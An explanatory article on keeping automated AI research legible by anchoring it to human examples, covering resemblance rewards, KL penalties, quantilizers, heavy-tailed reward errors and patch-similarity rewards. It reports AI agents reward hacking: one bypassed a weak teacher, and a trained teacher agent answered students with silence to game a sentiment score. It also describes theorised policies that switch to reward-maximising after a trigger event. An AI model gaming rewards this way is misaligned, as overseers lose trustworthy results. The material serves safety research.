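# Anchoring Automated AI Research to Human-Made Examples to Keep It Understandable

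## What does it mean to anchor AI research to human examples, and why do it?

Anchoring, in automated AI research, means keeping an AI system's research output close to work that people have made. Developers can do this by adding a term to the system's reward, limiting what the system may submit, or giving it a human-made starting point. AI systems now propose research ideas, run the experiments and write up the results. The simplest way to steer them is to reward the result alone, but such a reward does not favour methods that people can follow. The argument for anchoring is that if the output looked more like human work, human researchers could review it with the skills they already have. Whether that is true, and how much anchoring would reduce performance, are open questions.

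### From an idea to a written result

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes up results with little human help. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that does all three. It builds an archive of hypotheses, discards those too close to published work, writes and runs code, keeps notes in the style of a lab journal, and fills in a blank conference template section by section. Of three papers the team submitted to a workshop at a major machine learning conference, one scored above the average acceptance threshold.

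Other systems search for a single good method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had five agents at a time work on one fault in a small language model, such as deception. Each agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard, proposes a training method, trains the model for about half an hour, and posts the score. It repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours.

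People still steer much of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. But by mid-August the agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday, so they were already producing more work that needed checking than the available people could check.

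Reviewers of automated AI research typically get code, a description of the method, a paper and a log of what the system tried. These can be hard to read for ordinary reasons. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agent-written papers that ran past the page limit. One had no figures in its main text, while the human paper on the same question had 15, and people had to ask the agent for a final pass to improve readability.

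The evidence is mixed on whether another AI system could do the reviewing, so human readers still matter for now. Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer that predicted conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. But in *MLReplicate* (2026), which compared several automated research systems, automated and human ratings of the same papers correlated only weakly. Expert reviewers were also markedly stricter than an automated reviewer on 140 papers from *FARS* (2026), a system that turns research directions into complete papers.

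### A method nobody can explain

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory asks an automated researcher for a better way to train a small language model. Every candidate method gets the same computing budget and a score out of 100 on a benchmark. The best method people have devised scores 70. After several hundred attempts, the system finds one that scores 78. The new method reweights the training examples by a formula that has eleven terms and changes twice during training. Reviewers rerun the code and get the same score, but after reading the paper and the log, none of them can say why the method works.

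The benchmark score here is an outcome reward: a training or search signal that scores only the result. An anchor would add something to it, most simply a second term:

total reward = score + λ × resemblance

Resemblance measures how close an output is to human work in wording, structure, concepts or research decisions. Suppose it runs from 0 to 1, and the laboratory ranks methods by benchmark score plus λ times resemblance, where λ is the weight it gives resemblance. Suppose also that the unexplained method, which scores 78, has a resemblance of 0.2, and that the system has tried a variation on a well-known human technique that scores 74 with a resemblance of 0.8. The unexplained method wins 78 to 74 at λ = 0 but loses 80 to 82 at λ = 10, and the ranking switches at a λ of about 6.7. When the laboratory chooses the variation, it gives up four benchmark points. This is the capability cost,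 the performance lost because of the anchor at equal compute.

A constraint would instead rule out some submissions, such as any with a resemblance below 0.5. A starting point is looser still, since the search begins from a published human method but may then move away from it.

The formula uses resemblance to human-made examples as a proxy for understanding, and no term measures understanding itself. The proposal therefore depends on how good a proxy resemblance is.

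### Legibility and its three tests

The laboratory's actual goal is legibility, which is how well a reviewer of stated skill can, in a stated time, explain an output, predict its behaviour in a new case and find an error in it. The definition includes skill and time because almost anything is legible to a sufficiently expert reader who has a year to study it.

In the running example, the first test asks the reviewer to explain why the formula changes twice and what would happen if it did not. For the second, the reviewer predicts whether the gain will hold on a model four times the size. For the third, somebody plants a fault in the code, such as a leak of benchmark questions into the training data, and the reviewer has an afternoon to find it.

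All three are necessary because a reader can pass one and fail another. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment on explanations of an AI system's decisions. Participants predicted the system's decisions on 20 test trials, stated the rule behind the decisions, and rated the explanations. Researchers call the prediction task forward simulation. It makes sense to measure these separately because a wrong explanation can give someone a coherent understanding of the wrong feature. A reviewer who fluently explains the 78-point method may have the same problem. As for finding errors, human reviewers in *MLReplicate* identified fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations of machine-written papers, all of which looked like research on the surface.

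Legibility is easy to confuse with having a complete record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes auditability, people's ability to reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, their ability to understand those actions. The reviewers in the example have a perfect log but still don't understand what the agent did.

The other is correctness. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof came as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with no paper to explain it. Two mathematical organisations, one of them the body behind Lean, confirmed the result the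 next day. So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. AI research is in a worse position, because a benchmark score shows only that a number went up, which is a far weaker guarantee than a Lean check.

### "Alien science"

People who built one of these systems have stated the worry most clearly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic study from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked a team of agents to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. This problem is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The agents' methods far outscored those that two of the researchers had tuned by hand.

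Under the heading "Alien science", Wen and colleagues note that such agents could find ideas people would not have considered, and that somebody still has to verify them. So far, verification has been manageable. The agents' ideas drew on familiar material, such as training dynamics, consistency checks and probability theory, and the researchers spent far less time understanding and verifying them than they would have spent coming up with them. But if developers optimise only for outcome rewards, Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually, at which point science is "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest in one sentence that developers could introduce "legibility training", without specifying what it would reward or whether it would use human examples. Anchoring research to human examples is one way to do such training.

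The researchers, who know the field well, judged for themselves that the ideas were still understandable, and they didn't test this with outside readers. They did measure complexity, and found that the agents' code grew longer as scores rose at first, then levelled off in length while scores kept rising, which is mildly reassuring.

Overlap Density, one of the methods they call alien, scores each training example on four signals of how well the weak model's label fits the strong model's internal representation of the data, such as whether the example's nearest neighbours carry the same label. It then trains on the best-scoring half. The method is unusual but takes only a few sentences to explain. An idea can be unlike anything a person would have proposed and still be understandable, so an anchor strong enough to exclude every strange method would also exclude some that reviewers could have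 followed.

The same study also shows why it matters that people can read an agent's methods. Some agents reward hacked, meaning they raised the measured score without doing what it was meant to measure. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes an agent that noticed the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers detected the hacks and disqualified the entries. A similar trick hidden in an eleven-term formula would be much harder to spot, and Anthropic calls for people to inspect methods as well as results.

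### The price of breakthroughs

*The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay by the computational biologist Carter, argues that some loss of legibility may be inevitable if AI scientists are to make real breakthroughs. Carter uses chess as a model. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, and for a time a human working with a machine was the strongest player. By 2017, the program AlphaZero had taught itself the game in under four hours, and a human partner added nothing. Carter connects this to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that systems which fully exploit computation have repeatedly outperformed systems designed around human knowledge. On this view, anchoring an AI system to human examples is like giving a chess program a human partner, and it will hold the system back.

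The chess analogy has a weak point, which Carter partly concedes. Chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so people can tell that an engine is better without understanding its moves, whereas research has no comparably clear way to judge success. A powerful scientific intelligence could also change the concepts people use to describe the world, as germ theory and quantum mechanics did, which would make it even harder to judge whether it had succeeded. The essay relies on history and analogy and doesn't measure how much any particular breakthrough reduced legibility.

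Carter does not welcome incomprehensible science either. Discoveries have to become therapies, materials and policies, and those that people cannot interpret will go unused. Partial understanding can be enough: doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works, although a long chain of human experiments led up to it. Carter wants a "translation layer" between AI science and human science, with systems built to explain what other systems have found. This would leave the search free and rely on explanation afterwards, whereas anchoring restricts the search beforehand.

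### Form, concepts and design

How much an anchor restricts the research depends on which parts must resemble the human examples. If only the form of the write-up must, the 78-point method could keep its benchmark score. It would be described in a well-organised paper with an abstract, related work and ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time), but the eleven-term formula would be just as hard to understand as before.

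An anchor on concepts goes further by requiring the system to state and justify its method in terms that human researchers use, such as label noise or learning rate. A formula that couldn't be explained in those terms would lose reward. Of the three anchors, this one most directly addresses the possibility, raised by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that AI-written safety assessments could drift towards concepts unfamiliar to people. It is also the hardest to measure.

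An anchor on the design keeps the method itself close to methods that people have devised. In the example, the system would return something like the 74-point variation. This kind of anchor is likely to reduce capability the most, because the purpose of the search was to beat the human designs.

Existing systems contain weak versions of some of these. The AI Scientist's conference template fixes the form of its papers, and in one mode a human-written code template gives its experiments a starting design. Chen and colleagues began some of their runs from a researcher's idea, which the agent had to implement faithfully before it could move on.

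*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how close automated researchers come to human work when left to themselves. For 152 leading conference papers, the study gave a system the material the human authors had started from at each stage and scored how much of the human output it recovered, from 0 to 1. The system's best idea for each paper averaged 0.29, its experiment plans 0.36 and its written papers 0.65. The writing score is somewhat inflated, because at that stage the system received the human idea, plan and findings and had only to write them up. Still, the pattern suggests that automated researchers already come partway to human form, so an anchor on form would change less than an anchor on ideas.

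Surprisingly, the system's ideas scored low because they were more conventional than the humans' decisions. Most of the ideas combined elements of the papers it had been reading, and its experiment plans fell back on standard models and metrics. A low resemblance score on its own therefore does not show that a piece of research is strange. Si and colleagues ran their main experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model they chose so that it could not have seen the papers beforehand, and stronger systems may differ from humans in other ways.

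### Judging the output and judging the process

Everything so far concerns evaluating the output itself. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluation that focuses on an output from evaluation that focuses on the process that produced it. To judge a string theory textbook, one can read it and try to follow the claims, or look into its peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it. Most real judgements use both approaches. For example, a detective might believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same details would be very weak evidence that he was telling the truth.

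Resemblance to human examples might make an AI system's research easier to read. It might also be evidence of how the system did the research. Carlsmith considers training an AI system to imitate a top researcher so well that people could trust it to act like that researcher even where they cannot check the work, and calls it "a very open question" whether this would succeed. However, rewarding resemblance trains the system to make papers look human-made, and that look is good evidence of human-like work only if the system could not easily produce it without doing such work.

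The same difficulty affects logs of a model's reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company has tried not to supervise its models' written reasoning, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide anything there. Even so, the company's evaluations indicate that it can rely on this reasoning less and less. Rewarding the logs for looking human would add the pressure OpenAI has tried to avoid, which is a reason to anchor the method and the paper but not the reasoning.

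### Where the proposal stands

Anchoring automated research to human examples is a proposal that has not yet been tested directly. Searches in late 2026 found no published experiment that trains an automated researcher with a reward for resembling human examples and then measures whether reviewers understand its work better. The nearest studies cover only parts of this. Si and colleagues measure resemblance to human research decisions but do not train on it. Chen and colleagues start runs from human ideas and compare the resulting benchmark scores. They also require a short paper for every method, written before any results are in, so that a person can understand what the agent tried and why. A second AI model rejects the method if the paper and the code disagree. This check keeps the description accurate, but it does not show whether a reader could use the description to explain the method,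 predict its behaviour or find its faults.

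## How does a KL penalty hold a system near human behaviour, and what does it guarantee?

The most familiar anchor in AI training is the KL penalty, which subtracts reward in proportion to how far a system's probabilities have moved from a reference distribution. Developers estimate the reference distribution from human examples or take it from an earlier model. The KL penalty is one way to define the resemblance term in the formula "score + λ × resemblance". Training with this penalty is an optimization problem with a known mathematical solution, so one can work out exactly what a perfectly trained system would do and show that the penalty rules out less than one might expect.

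### Measuring the distance

Suppose an automated researcher chooses among several designs for an experiment. Let P(x) be the probability that it chooses design x, and H(x) the probability that a human researcher would. The KL divergence of the system from the humans is

KL(P‖H) = Σ P(x) × ln( P(x) / H(x) )

where the sum runs over all the designs. The ratio P(x)/H(x) is how many times more often the system chooses a design than a human would. The formula averages the logarithm of that ratio, weighting each design by how often the system chooses it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the system matches the humans exactly, the divergence is zero, and otherwise it is positive. A system that always picks a design humans pick 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

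The weighting makes the divergence rise more when a system does something humans rarely do than when it stops doing something they often do. A system that always picks a design humans pick 60% of the time has a divergence of only 0.51 nats from human behaviour. *ARMOR* (2026) observed this asymmetry while training language models. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the divergence in this direction, but the divergence in the opposite direction, which grows when a model drops behaviours the reference had, fell much more slowly. Penalising the first direction is probably better for legibility, because an unfamiliar method troubles a reviewer more than the absence of a familiar one. But a system can keep the penalty low while using only a small part of what human researchers do.

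### What a perfectly trained system would do

With a KL penalty, training maximises

expected score − β × KL(P‖H)

where β is the price of one nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

P*(x) = H(x) × exp( r(x) / β ) / Z

Here r(x) is the score of design x, and Z is the sum of H(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all designs. The system starts from the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and divides by Z so that the results add up to one.

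The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out line by line. Write r(x) as β × ln exp(r(x)/β) and gather the logarithms, and the objective becomes

β × ln Z − β × KL(P‖P*)

The first term does not depend on what the system does. The second is never positive and is zero only when P equals P*, so P* is optimal.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior belief and the score as evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the score perfectly measures what people want.

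For example, human researchers might choose among three designs with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, where the designs score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The third is the strange one. At β = 0.1, the weights are 0.60 × e⁵ ≈ 89, 0.39 × e⁶ ≈ 157 and 0.01 × e⁹ ≈ 81. Dividing each by their total, 327, gives shares of 27%, 48% and 25%.

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Mean score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
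| Human choices | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.54 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 55% | 43% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| β = 0.1 | 27% | 48% | 25% | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| β = 0.05 | 2% | 9% | 90% | 0.87 | 3.83 |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 mostly changes how often the system picks each design, but halving it to 0.05 makes the strange design dominate. β sits inside an exponential, so halving it squares the factor by which a higher score multiplies a design's odds. The third design's score lead of 0.4 over the first multiplies its odds by about 55 at β = 0.1 and by about 2,980 at β = 0.05. A developer cannot tell from β alone how human the output will be, because that also depends on how far apart the scores are.

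If humans would never choose a design, H(x) = 0, and the system can never choose it either, because zero times any finite number is zero. Giving the design any probability would also make the penalty infinite, because the divergence would involve dividing by zero. This is the only absolute guarantee a KL penalty offers, and it hardly ever applies to language models, because they compute probabilities with a softmax function, which never gives exactly zero. Theoretical work such as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) assumes that the reference gives every possible output some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy then does so too. It presents this as an advantage because the system keeps its variety, but it also means that the penalty discourages strange designs without forbidding them.

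### What ten nats can buy

Developers can also set a budget for the divergence instead of a price. Suppose the budget is 10 nats, which may sound strict, and consider a behaviour that the reference shows once in a million times. If the system shows it with probability p and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is

p × ln( p / 0.000001 ) + (1 − p) × ln( (1 − p) / 0.999999 )

This reaches 10 nats when p is about 0.76, so a system that stays within the budget could still produce the one-in-a-million behaviour about three times out of four. With a budget of just under 14 nats, it could do so every time.

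Small budgets also allow this behaviour, because the divergence is an average. With a budget of 0.08 nats, the system can show it once in a hundred times, ten thousand times the reference rate. The other 99 cases look normal and keep the average low.

Ten nats is also small compared with the divergence a long document can accumulate. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers usually apply the penalty to language models by comparing the log probability of each token, or word fragment, under the trained model with that under the reference. The divergence of the whole text is the sum of these differences. A research paper of 10,000 tokens that averages only 0.01 nats per token has a total divergence of 100 nats, far more than one bizarre decision about the experiment would require. The divergence between two sets of texts is never smaller than the divergence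 between the designs they describe, so a limit on the text also limits the design, but only very loosely.

### Limiting every option instead of the average

A quantilizer applies a stricter rule. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The agent ranks the options in a human-like distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random. The more human options are still more likely to be picked. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution. With q = 0.01, a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to at most one in ten thousand.

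A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000, never diverges from its reference by more than 10 nats. It can raise the probability of the one-in-a-million behaviour to about 2% at most, whereas a plain KL limit of 10 nats allows 76%.

In the three-design example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the strange design 10% of the time and the second design 90% of the time. Its mean score is 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 that the penalty reached at β = 0.1, where the strange design was picked 25% of the time. At q = 0.01, though, the quantilizer always picks the strange design, because that design ranks first and humans choose it 1% of the time. The rule limits how much more often the quantilizer picks a strange option than humans do, but this limit is not enough if even a few such picks are too many.

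The cap also limits harm that the score doesn't measure. Suppose human researchers leak benchmark questions into the training data once in 10,000 projects, and each leak does 1,000 units of harm. Their expected harm is 0.1 units per project, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 10 units. In general, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of following the human distribution, and MIRI reports Taylor's proof that no other strategy with the same limit on harm scores better.

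Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this guarantee holds if the score can overstate an action's value by any amount but can understate it only up to a limit. If the score can understate value without limit, either copying the humans or maximising the score gives a better guarantee than anything in between. Carey also examines rewards of the form "score + λ × resemblance". When the range of actions is continuous, a system that picks the single action with the highest weighted sum chooses one that has zero probability under the human distribution, so its true performance has no lower bound.

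Carey's experiments were less clear-cut than the theory. In three simple control and video games, the quantilizers learned from a deliberately flawed score and up to 3,835 recorded human runs per game. They beat agents that maximised the flawed score in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation in only one. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

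MIRI also notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of human distribution and behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition is a problem for research because an agent that quantilizes ten decisions in a row at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of decisions up to ten billion times as likely as it was among humans. Quantilizing whole research plans would avoid this, but it requires knowing how likely a human would be to carry out each plan.

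A KL penalty can come close to a quantilizer if developers replace the raw score with the output's rank among outputs from the reference. Ranking removes the advantage of an enormous score, which made the ordinary penalty so sensitive. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains language models on such ranks, calculates that the top 23% of outputs gain probability at β = 0.1, and only the top 5% at β = 0.01. If no single output starts with much of the probability, the formula for P* also implies that no output becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference.

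### When the reference is a prediction of humans

So far H has been the true distribution of human choices. Nobody has that distribution for research designs, so a developer would have to train a model on examples of human work and use its predictions instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this substitution can remove most of the protection.

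KL divergence does not behave like ordinary distance. If A is near B and B is near C, A can still be infinitely far from C. Suppose humans never delete failed runs from an experiment log. A predictor trained on their work cannot rule out deletion, so it gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand. The predictor is very good, and a system that copies it exactly incurs no penalty. Yet the system sometimes deletes failed runs, which no human would do, so its divergence from the humans is infinite.

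This gets worse in new situations. Cohen and colleagues describe an ideal predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave and gives shorter hypotheses more weight. Any such hypothesis can be extended with the clause "and once event E happens, maximise the reward". If E has never happened, the two versions have predicted all the past data equally well, and the second is only slightly longer, so the predictor still gives it some weight. If the clause adds 20 bits, that weight is about a millionth of the first version's. A reward-seeking system can wait for E and then switch to the behaviour in the clause, which adds around 14 nats to its total KL penalty, however long it keeps running.

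More human data hardly helps, because it makes the simplest event that has not yet happened only a little more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This matters a good deal for automated research, because the purpose of research is to reach situations that are not in the record.

The team then looked for the effect in a real model, the open-weight language model Mixtral. Mixtral played a student, and the team trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent was rewarded according to how positive a separate sentiment model rated the student's replies. The reference was Mixtral's prediction of what a teacher would write. The team could not tune a fixed penalty per nat, because either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned.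 They instead capped the KL divergence from the reference at 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget, but later ones used little, because a model that has just seen several empty replies predicts another. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. A language model that judged pairs of conversations preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. Ten nats corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. The agent therefore probably diverged from real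 teachers by more than the measured KL divergence.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, even though the KL divergence per token was lower. A per-token limit would have made the longer conversations look safer.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. In line with the theory, the agent pushed the predictor into a simple pattern unlike a teacher's. But in the theory, reward-maximising behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, whereas in the experiment silence just happened to be both simple and reward-maximising. The ideal predictor in the proof is also impossible to build, though Cohen and colleagues argue that predictors will move closer to it as they become more careful and open-minded.

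One proposed fix is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference. Suppose three hypotheses about human researchers remain plausible, and they put the probability of deleting failed runs at 2%, 1% and 0. An ordinary predictor would mix them and get about 1%, while the pessimistic imitator takes the lowest, 0. As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than humans do. A system within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of humans, and it cannot do anything they would never do.

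The lowest estimates usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system stops and asks a person for help. Requests become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over an unlimited future. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator or a good approximation of it, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also accept that it could limit a system capable of more than humans. An automated researcher kept close to such an imitator would probably ask for help most often when it had an original idea.

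### When the score is badly wrong

Even with a perfect reference, the score can be wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as true quality plus an error and study how well a KL penalty guards against that error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rare more slowly than any exponential.

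When the scores have a heavy tail, a system can reach any average score while staying as close to the reference as one likes. For example, if the reference scores above t with probability 1/t³, it scores above 1,000 once in a billion times. A system that raises this to once in a hundred gains more than 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Scoring above a million once in 100,000 times gives a similar gain with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. When those high scores come from errors, the system behaves like the reference nearly all the time and its true quality is no better, even though its average score looks excellent.

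With light tails, a limited divergence allows only a limited gain in score. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two reward models, which are models that score text in place of a human judge. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for inputs with extremely high scores found none worth exploiting, since using the best one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search could not cover every possible input, so Kwa and colleagues do not rule out catastrophic failure even with these models. They also warn that future reward models may have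 heavier-tailed errors, though bounding the score prevents catastrophic failure.

A benchmark score out of 100 is bounded, so this failure should not arise there, but ordinary reward hacking still can. If all the normal designs score 0.6 and a one-in-a-million exploit scores 1.0, the system chooses the exploit about 90% of the time at β = 0.025. Measures such as training speedup have no upper limit, so a timing bug could produce the sort of extreme value the theorem describes.

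The light-tailed guarantee assumes that errors are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is false in practice, and they give a light-tailed example in which dependence destroys the benefit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption and finds that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when quality and error both have light tails. It also gives a case where a heavy-tailed error leads to over-optimisation. The two papers seem to disagree about how much dependence matters under light tails, but they agree that heavy-tailed errors are dangerous.

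*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order. At order 1 it equals the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to options that have become much more likely, and at infinite order only the largest increase counts, which is what a quantilizer limits. With a limit of 10 nats, order 2 lets the one-in-a-million behaviour reach a probability of about 15%, compared with 76% under KL and 2% under the quantilizer. In the heavy-tailed example above, moving from scores of 1,000 to scores of a million cuts the KL divergence to almost nothing but raises the order-2 divergence from 11.5 nats to 18.4.

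Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in score for a broad class of heavy tails. They prove a similar limit for best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. In their experiments, higher Rényi orders reduced the inflation of the training score and kept it closer to the score from a stronger reward model. Common reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so one set of experiments, on a small language model, created heavy tails artificially by raising the scores to the sixth power or higher. In another set, the extreme scores came from token sequences that exploited weaknesses in the reward model. Heavy tails may therefore be uncommon in ordinary use but still appear when something is searching for the reward model's mistakes.

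Other researchers prefer to correct the score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar outputs, and finds that the KL penalty is then unnecessary. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the score of outputs that would be unusual for the original model, which again acts as a kind of anchor to that model.

A theoretical result also supports the penalty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a very capable agent maximising a flawed score will cause a catastrophe unless the score contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If a KL term instead holds the agent close enough to a default policy, then under certain conditions even a crude score can improve on the default. The theorem shows that such a score exists, but not how to find it or how tight to make the penalty.

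### The reference is usually an earlier model

In language-model training, the reference for the KL penalty is often the same model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which it learns to copy example answers, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The reference is seldom a record of human work. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model learns from outputs of the initial model, so its scores are most accurate near that model. The penalty is meant to keep those scores trustworthy, and any human character in the output comes from what the earlier model learned from people.

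A KL penalty therefore discourages departures from the earlier model more than it discourages strange behaviour. If the earlier model already writes incomprehensible code, the penalty helps preserve that habit. If the earlier model learned from text that other models wrote, the penalty anchors the new model partly to that text.

Developers may also move the reference during training. Ackermann and colleagues study reference resets, in which the current model periodically becomes the new reference, and find that they help keep the reward accurate. But if each round reaches its optimum, every reset adds another factor of exp(r/β), so ten rounds at β = 0.5 give the same result as one round at β = 0.05. In the three-design example, the strange design goes from 2% to 90%, although no round after the first looks like a large step from the one before.

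Many recent systems have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training models to reason at length, removes it on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) includes the penalty when it writes the standard objective, but sets β to zero. Ackermann and colleagues report that some recent large models were trained without the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards, partly because it slows training. Automated researchers built on such models may have had no anchor in the stage of training that taught them to solve hard problems.

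To anchor a system to human research, then, developers would have to build a reference for that purpose. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, mention training a model to copy expert behaviour and using that model as the reference. For research, this would require examples of the decisions human researchers made while doing the work, since a model trained only on finished papers would learn how people write up their work. A reference built this way would also be a learned predictor of humans, with the weakness that Cohen and colleagues describe.

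## How can a reward compare a research output with human examples?

A KL penalty compares probabilities, so it needs a model of everything a human researcher might have done. A reward can instead compare a finished output with examples of human work, which are much easier to collect. It can measure how much the output's text overlaps with a human solution, check the output against requirements taken from a published paper, or use a classifier that distinguishes human work from machine work. Researchers have also trained models to predict whether experts would approve of an idea, which is easily confused with measuring how closely the idea resembles human work.

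### Text overlap with a developer's patch

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a language model at Meta to fix bugs in real software. Their examples came from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Each one contained a bug report, the full text of the relevant files, and the patch (the set of edits) that a developer had written to fix the bug. The model reasoned about the bug and wrote its own patch, which earned

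reward = −1 if the format is wrong, otherwise similarity(model's patch, developer's patch)

The similarity score comes from a standard Python function. Python's documentation gives it as 2M/T, where T is the total number of characters in the two texts and M is the number of matches. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

A correct patch can score low because the function compares characters without running the code. Suppose a program contains the line `if count == limit:`, which should also trigger when the count is above the limit. The developer changes it to `if count >= limit:`. On that line, a model that writes `if count > limit:` scores 34/35, or 0.97, without fixing the bug. Writing `if not count < limit:` does fix it but scores only 32/39, or 0.82. A correct patch that changed a different function would score far lower.

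The reward therefore keeps the wording of the model's fix close to the human example, and with it the fix's location and design. It does not score the model's reasoning. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may stop the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

Even so, the training helped. Given the right files and one attempt at each bug, the model fixed 34.8% of the 500 real bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, up from 5.4% before training. Much of that gain came from better formatting, since the original model formatted only 12.2% of its edits correctly. A version trained to copy worked examples is a fairer comparison, because it handled the format reliably, and it fixed 29.6%. The paper's headline result, 41.0%, came from a longer procedure in which the model wrote 500 patches for each bug and used tests to choose among them, so running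 code also contributed to that result.

Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because the model almost never reproduced a developer's patch exactly. Research plans vary at least as much as patches, so a reward for resembling human research would also have to give partial credit.

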